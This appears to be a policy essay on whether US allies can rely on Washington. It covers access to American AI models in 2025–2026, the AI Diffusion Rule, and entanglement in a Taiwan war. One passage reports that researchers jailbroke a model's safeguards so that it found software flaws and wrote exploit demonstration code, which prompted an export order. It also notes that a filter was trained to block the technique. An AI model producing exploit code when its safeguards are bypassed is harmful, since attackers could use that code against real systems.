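The clearest case of pressure involved Ukraine, which has no defence treaty with the United States. President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued on camera at the White House on 28 February 2025. Within days the United States stopped delivering weapons to Ukraine, and on 5 March American officials confirmed that they had also paused intelligence sharing. Maxar, an American satellite company, then said that Washington had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government system that distributes commercial images. The United States lifted these measures on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

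The pause lasted about a week and ended when Ukraine made a concession, as one would expect if it was meant as pressure. Trump's envoy, Keith Kellogg, said publicly that the Ukrainians had brought the pause on themselves. American and Russian officials had also met without Ukraine in Saudi Arabia in February to discuss the war. Ukraine therefore faced all three forms of abandonment within a month.

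Washington might treat treaty allies better than it treated Ukraine, but their treaties do not mention satellite images or AI models. The images came from a private company, but its willingness to keep serving Ukraine made no difference because the accounts belonged to a US government programme.

American sanctions on the International Criminal Court raised a similar concern about office software. The court sits in The Hague, and nearly all of America's European allies belong to it. After it issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025 and applied them to its prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

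Microsoft acknowledged that the sanctioned official no longer had access to its services and said it had been in contact with the court since February. But it denied that it had ever ceased or suspended services to the court as a whole. By its account, the cut-off was much narrower than some European politicians suggested. It still followed from a government decision, since US sanctions restrict what American companies may do for sanctioned people. Later in 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Although only one account had been lost, Washington could have extended the sanctions to the whole court.

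### The ranking of allies in the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have divided buyers of advanced AI chips into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, would have faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes would have got almost nothing. Most other countries would have had a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though approved companies and cooperative governments could have got more.

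This middle group included 19 of the 31 NATO members other than the United States, and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Poland was in it, although it hosts American troops and spends a larger share of its income on defence than almost any other NATO country. Portugal, a founding member of the alliance, was in it too. A company could have built a large data centre more easily in Germany than across the border in Poland, even though both countries belong to the EU's single market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected.

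The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and a few close partners. These security and industrial aims don't suggest a wish to abandon Poland, but its ranking of countries gave allies a reason to doubt that military loyalty would earn them equal access to AI.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. One reason it gave was harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. The withdrawal meant that no ally lost chips under the national caps, but the 18 favoured partners lost a written assurance that they would remain in the top group.

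### How Anthropic rationed Mythos

A company began a stricter form of rationing. In April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than most people. Because attackers could use the model to break into systems as well as defenders to repair them, Anthropic gave an early version, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) put their number at roughly 200, including the US government. They later included NATO, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

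Britain did well at first, when its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangers, was among the first organisations outside the United States to examine Mythos Preview. In the institute's tests, the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks over 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

The EU waited longer for access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still had none when OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, offered the Commission one of its models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* described the growing pressure on Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic had just declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The contrast between the two developers suggests that, until the end of May, Anthropic's own caution did more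 to delay EU access than any American policy towards Europe.

Anthropic offered ENISA access after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. The EU then had to set up secure arrangements for using the model, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained, so the EU caused some of the remaining delay itself. The US government intervened before the two sides could agree on terms.

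### The order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

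The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including American customers. Hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain lost a tool they had built into their work, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (2026).

Amazon researchers had prompted the directive by finding a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. An official gave another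 reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

Anthropic considered the danger minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests of older, weaker models on the same problems. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the dispute, but its specific comparison suggests that a foreign intelligence service would have gained little from this jailbreak. The comparison does not show that the safeguards would have withstood later jailbreaks.

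The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help evaluate them and computing power for its testing. The table compares what different users could access before and after the order, using dates from Anthropic, Constantin and Techzine.

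| User | Before the order of 12 June | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers, American and foreign | Fable 5 from 9 June | Fable 5 again from 1 July |
| Selected US organisations | Mythos 5 from 9 June | Mythos 5 again after US approval on 26 June |
| Some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos | Mythos Preview | Kept Mythos Preview throughout |
| ENISA | An offer of Mythos, but no working access | Mythos 5 in September, without the newer Mythos 5.1 |
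| Britain's AI Security Institute | Early testing of Mythos Preview and of Fable 5's safeguards | No Mythos 5.1 as of September |

Allied customers lost access to Fable 5 for no longer than Americans did, and Washington made no demand of its allies. Both facts count against the idea that it meant to punish them. But access returned for both groups at the same time only because Anthropic could not separate them. The order itself covered foreigners and exempted Americans, and when the government began to allow Mythos 5 again, it started with organisations in the United States.

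The order also treated even the closest allies, such as Canada, no differently from China. DW noted that it could have stopped Anthropic's own staff in Canada or Britain from using the models. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had favored some allies and disappointed others by ranking them lower.

### Allies ask for an exception

Allied leaders spent the following days trying to get exemptions. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, reportedly pressed the White House to exempt the United Kingdom, but a source close to Trump put the chance of this at zero, according to The Next Web. An exemption would also have been hard to carry out, because a company unable to tell Americans from foreigners would have struggled to identify British users.

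The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met that week at Evian in France and discussed giving the most advanced models to "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. The difference would matter to an ally because, if Washington approves individual companies, a German bank could get a model that the German government cannot. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, also raised European access with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. No ally is known to have won a separate exemption before the controls ended for everyone.

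Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the financial crisis of 2008. In his view, a system becomes fragile when too much of it depends on one provider. This problem differs from abandonment, because a fault or a bankruptcy at Anthropic could have had the same effect on Canadian users as the order did. Buying from several suppliers would protect Canada against all three, but much less well against a government that could restrict every American supplier at once.

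### Was Anthropic the target?

The order may have resulted from Washington's quarrel with Anthropic and affected allies only incidentally. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Axios reported that officials had also tried and failed to make the company pause the June release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its deployment, which makes the reversal look stranger.

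This explanation became less convincing on 25 June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the administration had cited security concerns in asking OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. The request points to a wider policy of controlling who gets the most capable models, though bad relations with Anthropic may have made the June order harsher.

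An ally cannot easily predict how this policy will work. Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies, a power the department had never used before. Export control experts told Reuters that the law might not apply, because customers reach the models over the internet and the company exports nothing. Only the companies in the process would see the details of the government's framework for evaluating new models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the June controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in comments that CyberScoop reported.

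Unclear rules can make an ally afraid even if it trusts the patron's intentions. Suppose the patron's officials don't want to harm Britain but restrict some model for a few weeks every year, for reasons British ministers cannot foresee. A hospital that relies on the model needs a backup just as much as if the restrictions were hostile. Good intentions matter more in the long run, because they make access likely to return.

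### Britain's testers lose their place

The next dispute involved Britain, perhaps the ally with the best claim to trust. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. But on 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Kelly (2026) reported a second refusal by Anthropic later that month in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

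The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from the British testers. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter justification: "Because they're American companies." It is unclear whether Anthropic's refusal in early September was its own choice or an early response to the government's wishes.

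The administration dropped the request within about two and a half weeks of these reports. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph story of 11 October saying that developers could again give the institute early access. Because the request came with no known demand on Britain and ended quickly, it looks more like a decision about who should get access first than an attempt to abandon an ally.

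Getting a new model later than the Americans can still harm an ally. When the model finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker can publish a repair that protects British users along with everyone else. But American teams have little reason to search for flaws in the software that runs a British tax office or hospital, so those systems are exposed if an attacker gets a similar model while the British are waiting. The United States also loses from the delay, since the institute might find a danger that American testers have missed.

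### Why a patron holds back

A patron has several reasons to withhold a model from a friendly government. Someone might steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The thief could then run the model, and neither the company that made it nor Washington could take it back. Remote access is safer because the weights stay on the company's machines and the company can shut out a user who misbehaves. But an authorised user might still let others in, pass on what the model found, or misuse the model, with or without bypassing its safeguards.

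A little arithmetic shows how the danger of leakage grows with the number of users. The figures are invented. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance a year of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, and that these chances are independent. With n organisations, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Organisations with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Added chance from one more organisation |
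|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.6 percentage points |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.1 percentage points |

The figures in the middle column give a company or government a reason to keep the group small. The last column shows that excluding one careful ally is harder to justify after 200 other organisations have joined, because a leak has become likely with or without it. This argument fails if the ally is much less secure than the rest, or if it wants copies of the weights when the others have only remote access. It also doesn't account for some leaks being worse than others. Still, a patron that keeps out a trusted government while admitting many private companies probably has some reason besides the number of users.

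Allies could fear being cut off because compute is scarce. The most capable models need a lot of it, and use in Paris takes up machines that a customer in Chicago might want. If demand grew faster than the supply of chips, an American government could put domestic users first even if it had no dispute with France. Officials and companies hardly mentioned scarcity when they explained the restrictions of 2026, but it could become more important as AI does more of the economy's work.

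These reasons for caution also conflict with a nervous ally's strongest wish, to have the model's weights on its own machines. That would best protect the ally from a cut-off, but for the patron it is the arrangement in which a theft would do the most damage.

An ally that waited could still get access, as ENISA did to Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to provide it. That month ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The June order explains some of the delay with Mythos, but ENISA's quick access to a rival model suggests that the two companies' different approaches also mattered. The EU had gained leverage in August, when its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on the riskiest general-purpose models took effect,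 though the Commission has not said whether this helped ENISA get access.

### Greenland and the loss of trust

The restrictions on AI came after a dispute that had already damaged European confidence. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Denmark, Britain, France and Germany, until the United States reached a deal to buy Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark. The tariffs were to start at 10% in February and rise to 25% in June. Within days Trump ruled out using force, and later the same day he announced the framework of an agreement with NATO's secretary general and dropped the tariff threat.

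In the dispute over Greenland, the United States itself was threatening Denmark, its ally. Denmark's military intelligence service had warned in December 2025 that the United States was using its economic power to impose its will and no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. Snyder's two fears do not quite cover this case, because both assume that the danger comes from outside the alliance and that the patron might respond too little or too much.

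The dispute over Greenland didn't involve AI, and Washington did not threaten to cut off any software. But it changed what a prudent European government had to plan for. A country that worries only about Russia can reasonably store its files with an American company, since the United States would have no reason to interfere with them in a war against Russia. If the country might also face American demands over its own territory, Washington could threaten to interfere with those files. Europeans had been discussing their dependence on American cloud services for years, so it is hard to say how much of the later concern the Greenland dispute caused.

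Polls show that trust in the United States was already low. In November 2025, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed 25,949 people in 21 countries. It asked whether they saw the United States as an ally that shared their country's interests and values, a necessary partner their country had to cooperate with, a rival, or an adversary. Across the EU countries surveyed, only 16% chose "ally", while 20% chose "rival" or "adversary". The most common answer was "necessary partner", which fits a state that depends on a patron without fully trusting it.

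In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 people in 24 countries how much confidence they had in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs. In the median country, 34% had confidence and 62% did not. These figures measure opinion of one president, which could recover under the next. The *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper came much closer to measuring fear of abandonment with a postal survey in Japan in the same period, in which 77% of respondents doubted that the United States would really protect their country in a crisis.

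These surveys predate the tariff threat over Greenland and the June order, so they cannot measure the effect of either. They also included no question about whether people expected to lose access to American AI. Someone who doubts that the US Navy would defend Japan may never have considered that possibility.

Governments have reacted less dramatically than the polls might suggest. In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the EU also sent a delegation to Washington to plan talks on frontier models, while insisting that its own laws were not up for negotiation. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were concluding they should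 work with American suppliers where possible and otherwise build without them. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

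## Could allies be drawn into a war over Taiwan or its chips?

Fighting in its patron's war would harm an ally far more than losing an AI model for a few weeks. For US allies in Asia, the most likely such war is one over Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and says it may take by force. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. American law still requires Washington to help the island defend itself, mainly by selling it weapons, but leaves open whether American forces would fight. No ally has promised to fight for Taiwan either, but several host American forces nearby, and all need the chips Taiwan makes.

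### How the war would reach each ally

Japan is the most exposed ally. It hosted about 55,000 US military personnel in 2022, more than any other country, according to *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The US-Japan treaty commits the United States to defend Japan. In return, EurAsian Times explains, American forces may use Japanese bases to keep the peace in the Far East, which includes Taiwan. Washington has agreed to consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from these bases, and the Japanese prime minister would make the final decision. But if American aircraft flew from Okinawa to attack Chinese ships, China would have a strong reason to bomb the base they used.

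South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, whose main task is to deter North Korea. Washington has long wanted "strategic flexibility", meaning the freedom to send them elsewhere in a crisis. In a 2006 joint statement, South Korea accepted the need for this flexibility, and the United States accepted that South Korea would not join a regional conflict against the will of its people. Seoul still has reason to fear both entrapment and abandonment. If American squadrons left Korea to fight China, Beijing might treat South Korea as a participant, while North Korea would face a weaker defence. Cancian and colleagues assume that two of the four US fighter squadrons in Korea would leave.

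The Philippines has moved closer to involvement in a Taiwan war since that study appeared. The study's most likely scenario kept the country neutral, partly because a recent president, Rodrigo Duterte, had tried to balance between Washington and Beijing. Within months, his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., gave American forces access to four more military sites, making nine in all. Three of the new sites are in northern Luzon, the part of the country nearest Taiwan. In 2025 Marcos said that geography and the many Filipinos living in Taiwan would make it impossible for the Philippines to stay out of an all-out war there.

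Australia is much farther away and allows no permanent foreign bases, but American marines and aircraft rotate through the north, and a joint intelligence station at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, would be useful in almost any American war. The two governments plan to rotate up to four US submarines through a base near Perth from 2027. Under the AUKUS pact with Britain and the United States, Australia is due to buy several American nuclear-powered submarines in the early 2030s. Critics in Australia suspect that Washington would sell such scarce boats only to a country it expected to fight alongside. The Australian government says it made no promise about Taiwan in return.

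Cancian and colleagues judge that European countries would probably limit themselves to economic sanctions. Britain and France could send a small aircraft carrier or a submarine, but these would arrive too late to affect the first weeks of the war. Sanctions would still hurt European economies, since China could respond by withholding minerals that European factories need.

### What the war games found

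Cancian and colleagues tested how much these choices matter with a war game of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. Teams moved forces on a map in turns representing three and a half days, and most games covered about three weeks of fighting. Fixed rules decided the results of combat, based on weapons data and past operations such as the Normandy landings. The researchers ran the game 24 times. Three runs used the assumptions they thought most likely, and the rest changed some of them.

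In the most likely case, Japan lets the United States fight from its bases at once but sends its own forces into battle only after China attacks Japanese territory. The researchers call this Japan's path of least resistance, because it spares the government a hard decision at home and a confrontation with Washington. It also lets China decide whether Japanese forces fight. The Chinese players left the bases alone in one of the three runs and struck airfields across the country in the other two. When the assumptions favoured China, its players attacked Japan every time.

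Taiwan stayed autonomous in most runs, but its defenders suffered heavy losses. The table shows average losses per run, along with those from a separate game held by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, as reported by Taipei Times (2023).

| Game | Japanese aircraft lost | Japanese ships lost | US aircraft lost | US ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, most likely assumptions | 112 | 26 | 270 | 17 |
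| CSIS, assumptions favouring China | 161 | 14 | 484 | 14 |
| CSIS, assumptions favouring the defenders | 90 | 16 | 200 | 8 |
| Sasakawa Peace Foundation | 144 | 15 | 400 | 19 |

Japan loses at least as many ships as the United States in all three CSIS rows. Its whole fleet is within range of Chinese missiles, while the US Navy can keep some ships back. In the Sasakawa game, Japanese military losses were 2,500 people, and hundreds to 1,000 civilians were killed or wounded.

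Mark Cancian told Fox News that the United States "can't win the war without" Japan, chiefly because American fighters have no other bases near enough. The game supports a slightly weaker claim. China won the run in which Japan stayed neutral, and the United States lost four aircraft carriers. But the researchers had also removed the threat from American bombers in that run, to find out what it would take for China to win. Bombers flying from outside the region with enough anti-ship missiles might still have stopped the invasion. Even so, Japanese neutrality was one of the two changes that helped China most. The other was the United States staying out, in which case Chinese forces took Taipei after ten weeks.

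A war game cannot predict whether an ally would grant access, because the game's designers have to assume the answer. Research shows that governments in a crisis often make different decisions from the ones they led their partner to expect in peacetime. John Culver, a former US intelligence officer, expected nearly all of America's Asian allies and partners to refuse if asked in advance to help prevent a Chinese conquest.

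Newer war games cover other ways a war could spread. CSIS ran one about a Chinese blockade 26 times, with scenarios that ranged, according to its *Report Launch*, from Chinese crews boarding merchant ships to a wider war with attacks on US bases in Japan. A blockade might test allies more subtly than an invasion, since they would face a series of smaller requests, perhaps to escort a convoy or refuel a destroyer, and any of these could lead to shooting. A game at the Heritage Foundation (2026) began three weeks into an invasion, with Japan, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines giving varying degrees of support. By then both sides had raised their nuclear readiness and China had dropped its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, so an ally that had agreed to lend an airfield would already be part of a nuclear confrontation.

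### Washington asks for an answer

Pentagon planners cannot rely on an allied base unless they know they may use it. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, had been pressing Japan and Australia to say what they would do in a war over Taiwan. According to *Dawn*, the request surprised both governments because the United States has not itself unconditionally guaranteed to defend the island. Colby replied on social media that some allies "might not welcome frank conversations" but that all had to contribute more to deterrence.

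Australia refused to commit troops "in advance". Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, said the government of the day would decide whether to send them. Japan's defence ministry also said it was difficult to answer a hypothetical question. Asia Times (2025) took this caution as a sign of unreliability, complaining that Japan seemed to expect to do as it pleased while the Americans handled a war, and that Australia's prime minister was visiting Beijing that week.

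The dispute reflects Snyder's point that vague promises leave more freedom to the state that makes them. Washington wanted its allies to give up that freedom while it kept its own. If Australia had agreed, it would have been obliged to fight in a war that the United States could still decide to start or avoid. We would expect a government that feared entrapment to refuse in public, but one that only wanted to keep its trade with China would have said much the same.

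### The cost of Takaichi's remark

Four months later, on 7 November 2025, Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, came closer to an answer when she told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could, at worst, create a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. The phrase comes from a 2015 law that lets Japanese forces fight, even if nobody has attacked Japan, when an attack on a country with close ties to Japan endangers Japan's own survival. In a war over Taiwan, that country would most likely be the United States, since Japan does not recognise Taiwan as a state. No sitting prime minister had previously given such a specific example of how Tokyo might respond to a Taiwan crisis, according to *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026).

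China retaliated against Japan by halting seafood imports again, warning Chinese tourists to stay away, and restricting exports of rare earths and of goods with military uses. Chinese shipments of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same period of 2026. Supplies of dysprosium and terbium oxide, which are used in electric car magnets, almost stopped. Even so, 49% of Japanese companies in an October survey planned to keep their operations in China as they were, up from 39% a year earlier.

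American support for Japan was uneven. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump, after a call from Xi Jinping, China's leader, advised Takaichi not to provoke Beijing over Taiwan. The Japanese government denied that he had asked her to tone down her remarks. If the newspaper was right, Japan had moved towards the clarity that the Pentagon wanted in July, but in November the president preferred that it keep quiet. Japan lost trade because of its statement and got no firmer American promise in return.

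The quarrel has continued for more than a year. In October 2026, CNA's *Decoding Japan PM Takaichi’s ‘important neighbour’ message to China* (2026) reported that experts thought both governments were looking for ways to repair relations. But on 6 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still put all the blame on Japan, according to Global Times' *Japan still going in circles, failing to correct mistakes* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Takaichi attended a regional summit in China later that month but went home without formal talks with Xi, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*. She said there that Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed since 1972. She declined to discuss hypothetical cases when asked about her remark of the year before, which she has not withdrawn.

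### Would Japan be fighting for itself?

Whether such a war would be entrapment depends on each ally's own stake in Taiwan, and Japan's is large. Its westernmost island, Yonaguni, is only about 120 kilometres from Taiwan, and more than 99% of its trade by volume travels by sea, some of it through waters near Taiwan. RAND's *Japan Should Help Sink China's Invasion Fleet* (2026) argues that a Chinese victory would put a hostile great power on Japan's border and might leave Japan without a credible ally. On that view, defending Taiwan would be self-defence for Japan.

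The argument does not settle how much Japan should risk. CSIS assumed that Japan would stay neutral if the United States did, because fighting China alone would be too dangerous. But Japan could have its own interest in the war even if it would not fight alone. A better test would be whether Japan would want the United States to fight if Tokyo could decide. It probably would if China invaded without provocation. Japanese leaders might feel differently if the war began because Taiwan had declared independence, or because Washington had moved troops to the island in a crisis and China attacked to forestall them.

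Australia and South Korea have weaker reasons to fight. Chinese control of Taiwan would not directly threaten Australia, and South Korea has a more immediate enemy in North Korea. Both may care more about losing US protection than about losing Taiwan. Entrapment therefore describes their position better, because they would be fighting partly to keep an alliance they need for other purposes.

An ally can also draw its patron into a war. EurAsian Times points out that if Japan entered a war over Taiwan early, the United States would have to defend it, even if Washington had hoped to stay out. Takaichi's remark may therefore have made some Americans worry about being entrapped themselves.

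### Do the chips make war more likely?

AI gives the great powers another reason to care about Taiwan. Lin (2026) suggests in *Xi's Trump visit puts Taiwan's AI boom in crossfire* that the island's hold on AI chipmaking could decide which of them wins the technology race. If so, Washington would have a much stronger motive to fight, and its allies would be in more danger of having to join.

China would gain little usable chipmaking capacity by conquering Taiwan, because TSMC's factories need steady deliveries of foreign parts and chemicals, which would stop as soon as war began. But China could deny the chips to everyone else. Nvidia's lead over Huawei in AI compute is at least 25 to one in 2026. By a rough estimate, that ratio would fall to about five to one if Taiwan's output vanished and factories in the United States had been supplying a fifth of the leading chips. The United States would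 also keep most of the compute it already had. Losing Taiwan would therefore badly slow American AI without immediately putting China ahead. This estimate is optimistic for the United States, because it assumes that American factories could run without Taiwanese engineers or packaging and that Korean memory would still arrive through a war zone.

Many Taiwanese hope that the chips will prevent a war. Craig Addison, a journalist, popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used it in a 2021 essay. The idea is that China will not attack because a war would cut off chips that its own industry needs, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because its economy needs them too.

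Both parts of the shield argument have problems. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and a leadership that saw the island as a matter of national unity might accept a severe economic loss to get it. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was its best customer for gas. US export controls have also weakened the first part, because China now loses less from a halt in production of chips it isn't allowed to buy. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would give the United States a decisive military advantage, they might even attack to stop production.

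How much Taiwan's chip factories matter to a US decision to intervene depends on when Washington makes it. Before a war, the factories give Washington good reason to threaten China with intervention. After a Chinese bombardment, they may already have stopped, and sending the US Navy would not restore production for years. The chips would then be a weaker reason to fight than they had been to threaten, and China could foresee this. The threat might still deter China if Beijing expected Washington to fight for other reasons, such as protecting its reputation.

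*Broken Nest* (2021), a paper by the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that conquest would bring no economic reward. American and allied interests could diverge over such a plan. An American strategist who cares most about the AI lead might prefer ruined factories to Chinese ones, while a German carmaker would rather have the chips, whoever governs the island. An ally can share Washington's wish to keep Taiwan free and still not consider a war over AI supremacy its own.

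### What Arizona does to each fear

The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on chips made in Taiwan. TSMC has committed $165 billion to a complex of factories in Arizona, according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). Taiwan's government has pledged $250 billion of investment in the American chip industry, including TSMC's plans. In May 2026, Trump said he would like to see "everybody making chips over in Taiwan" come to America.

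An example with invented numbers shows why this move affects allies differently. Suppose that keeping the chips flowing is worth 100 to the United States if Taiwan makes all of them, and proportionately less if it makes fewer. Other reasons to defend Taiwan, such as its democracy and its position, are worth 40, and the harm from a war is 90. Defending Taiwan is then worth 140 − 90 = 50 to the United States if Taiwan makes every chip, and 25 if it makes three-quarters of them. If Taiwan makes less than half, the value is negative, and the United States would stay out if it considered only these factors.

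An ally that fears being dragged into a war over Taiwan, as South Korea might, is safer when the United States has less reason to fight, but Taiwan then loses its defender. Japan would have mixed feelings, because it fears both a war and the consequences of China winning without one. Moving chip factories out of Taiwan could also raise the risk of an attack, if China concluded that Washington no longer cared enough to intervene. A war close to Japan or the Philippines could easily spread to them, whatever the United States decided.

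Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has drawn the opposite conclusion about Taiwan's safety. In September 2025 he proposed that America make half of the chips it needs at home, and argued that a country without its own supply would struggle to defend anybody. The argument has some merit, because a blockade that cut off chips to American weapons factories and data centres would give Washington a reason to settle quickly. In the example, a domestic supply would reduce the harm a war did to the United States as well as the value of the chips, so the United States would fight for longer before stopping. Taiwan's government rejected the even split. In March, when TSMC enlarged its Arizona plans, Ma Ying-jeou, a former president from the opposition, had already accused the government of handing the company to Trump as a protection fee.

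The shift will take years and the threshold in the example is hypothetical, so no one can say how much chip production in Arizona has changed American calculations so far. But the direction of the shift is clear enough to give Taiwan reason to worry.

### What Trump and Xi said about Taiwan

That worry has grown because the United States, Taiwan's main arms supplier, now discusses those arms with China. Trump and Xi met four times between October 2025 and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Busan, South Korea, Trump said Taiwan had not come up.

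In Beijing in May 2026, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between China and the United States and warned of "clashes and even conflicts" if Washington handled it badly. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that American policy was unchanged and that taking Taiwan by force would be "a terrible mistake" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Trump was less reassuring. He had been holding back a $14 billion weapons package for Taiwan, and he told Fox News that its approval depended on China and that it was "a very good negotiating chip". *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the last thing America needed was "a war that's 9,500 miles away".

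Before Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, Beijing is believed to have threatened to cancel the visit if the United States approved the package, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). The package stayed on hold, and the two men did not discuss Taiwan in detail (Chew, 2026, *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked Washington to "do the right thing". Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, at least according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). That wording is decades old, but China wants Washington to say that it opposes independence. In May, Semafor described this as a major concession that Trump was unlikely to make.

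The United States has not formally abandoned Taiwan, and some of its support has continued. ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) notes that an earlier $11 billion arms package is going ahead and that five long-delayed fighter jets arrived in October and November. The American and Taiwanese coast guards have patrolled together. Some of the delays reflect a missile shortage rather than weaker support, because American factories cannot make enough missiles while the war with Iran is using them up. Taiwanese opinion has hardly changed in five years, with about half the public expecting the United States to send troops if China invaded.

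The talks are hard for other allies to interpret. A deal that traded away support for Taiwan would lower the chance of a war that might trap Australia, but Japan would also learn from it that Washington was willing to bargain over matters Tokyo considers vital. Henry's account of reliability predicts this split, since each ally will judge the patron by whether it values Taiwan as that ally does.

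### Allies in Vietnam and Iraq

Research on entanglement has mostly asked whether allies drag the United States into wars. Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) found only five possible cases since 1945: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Beckley thinks even these are doubtful, because the United States had its own reasons to act. The United States usually avoids entanglement because a superpower with many allies can use loopholes, ignore burdensome commitments and play its partners off against one another. Few allies can do any of that to the United States, so the finding is weak evidence that they could stay out of its wars.

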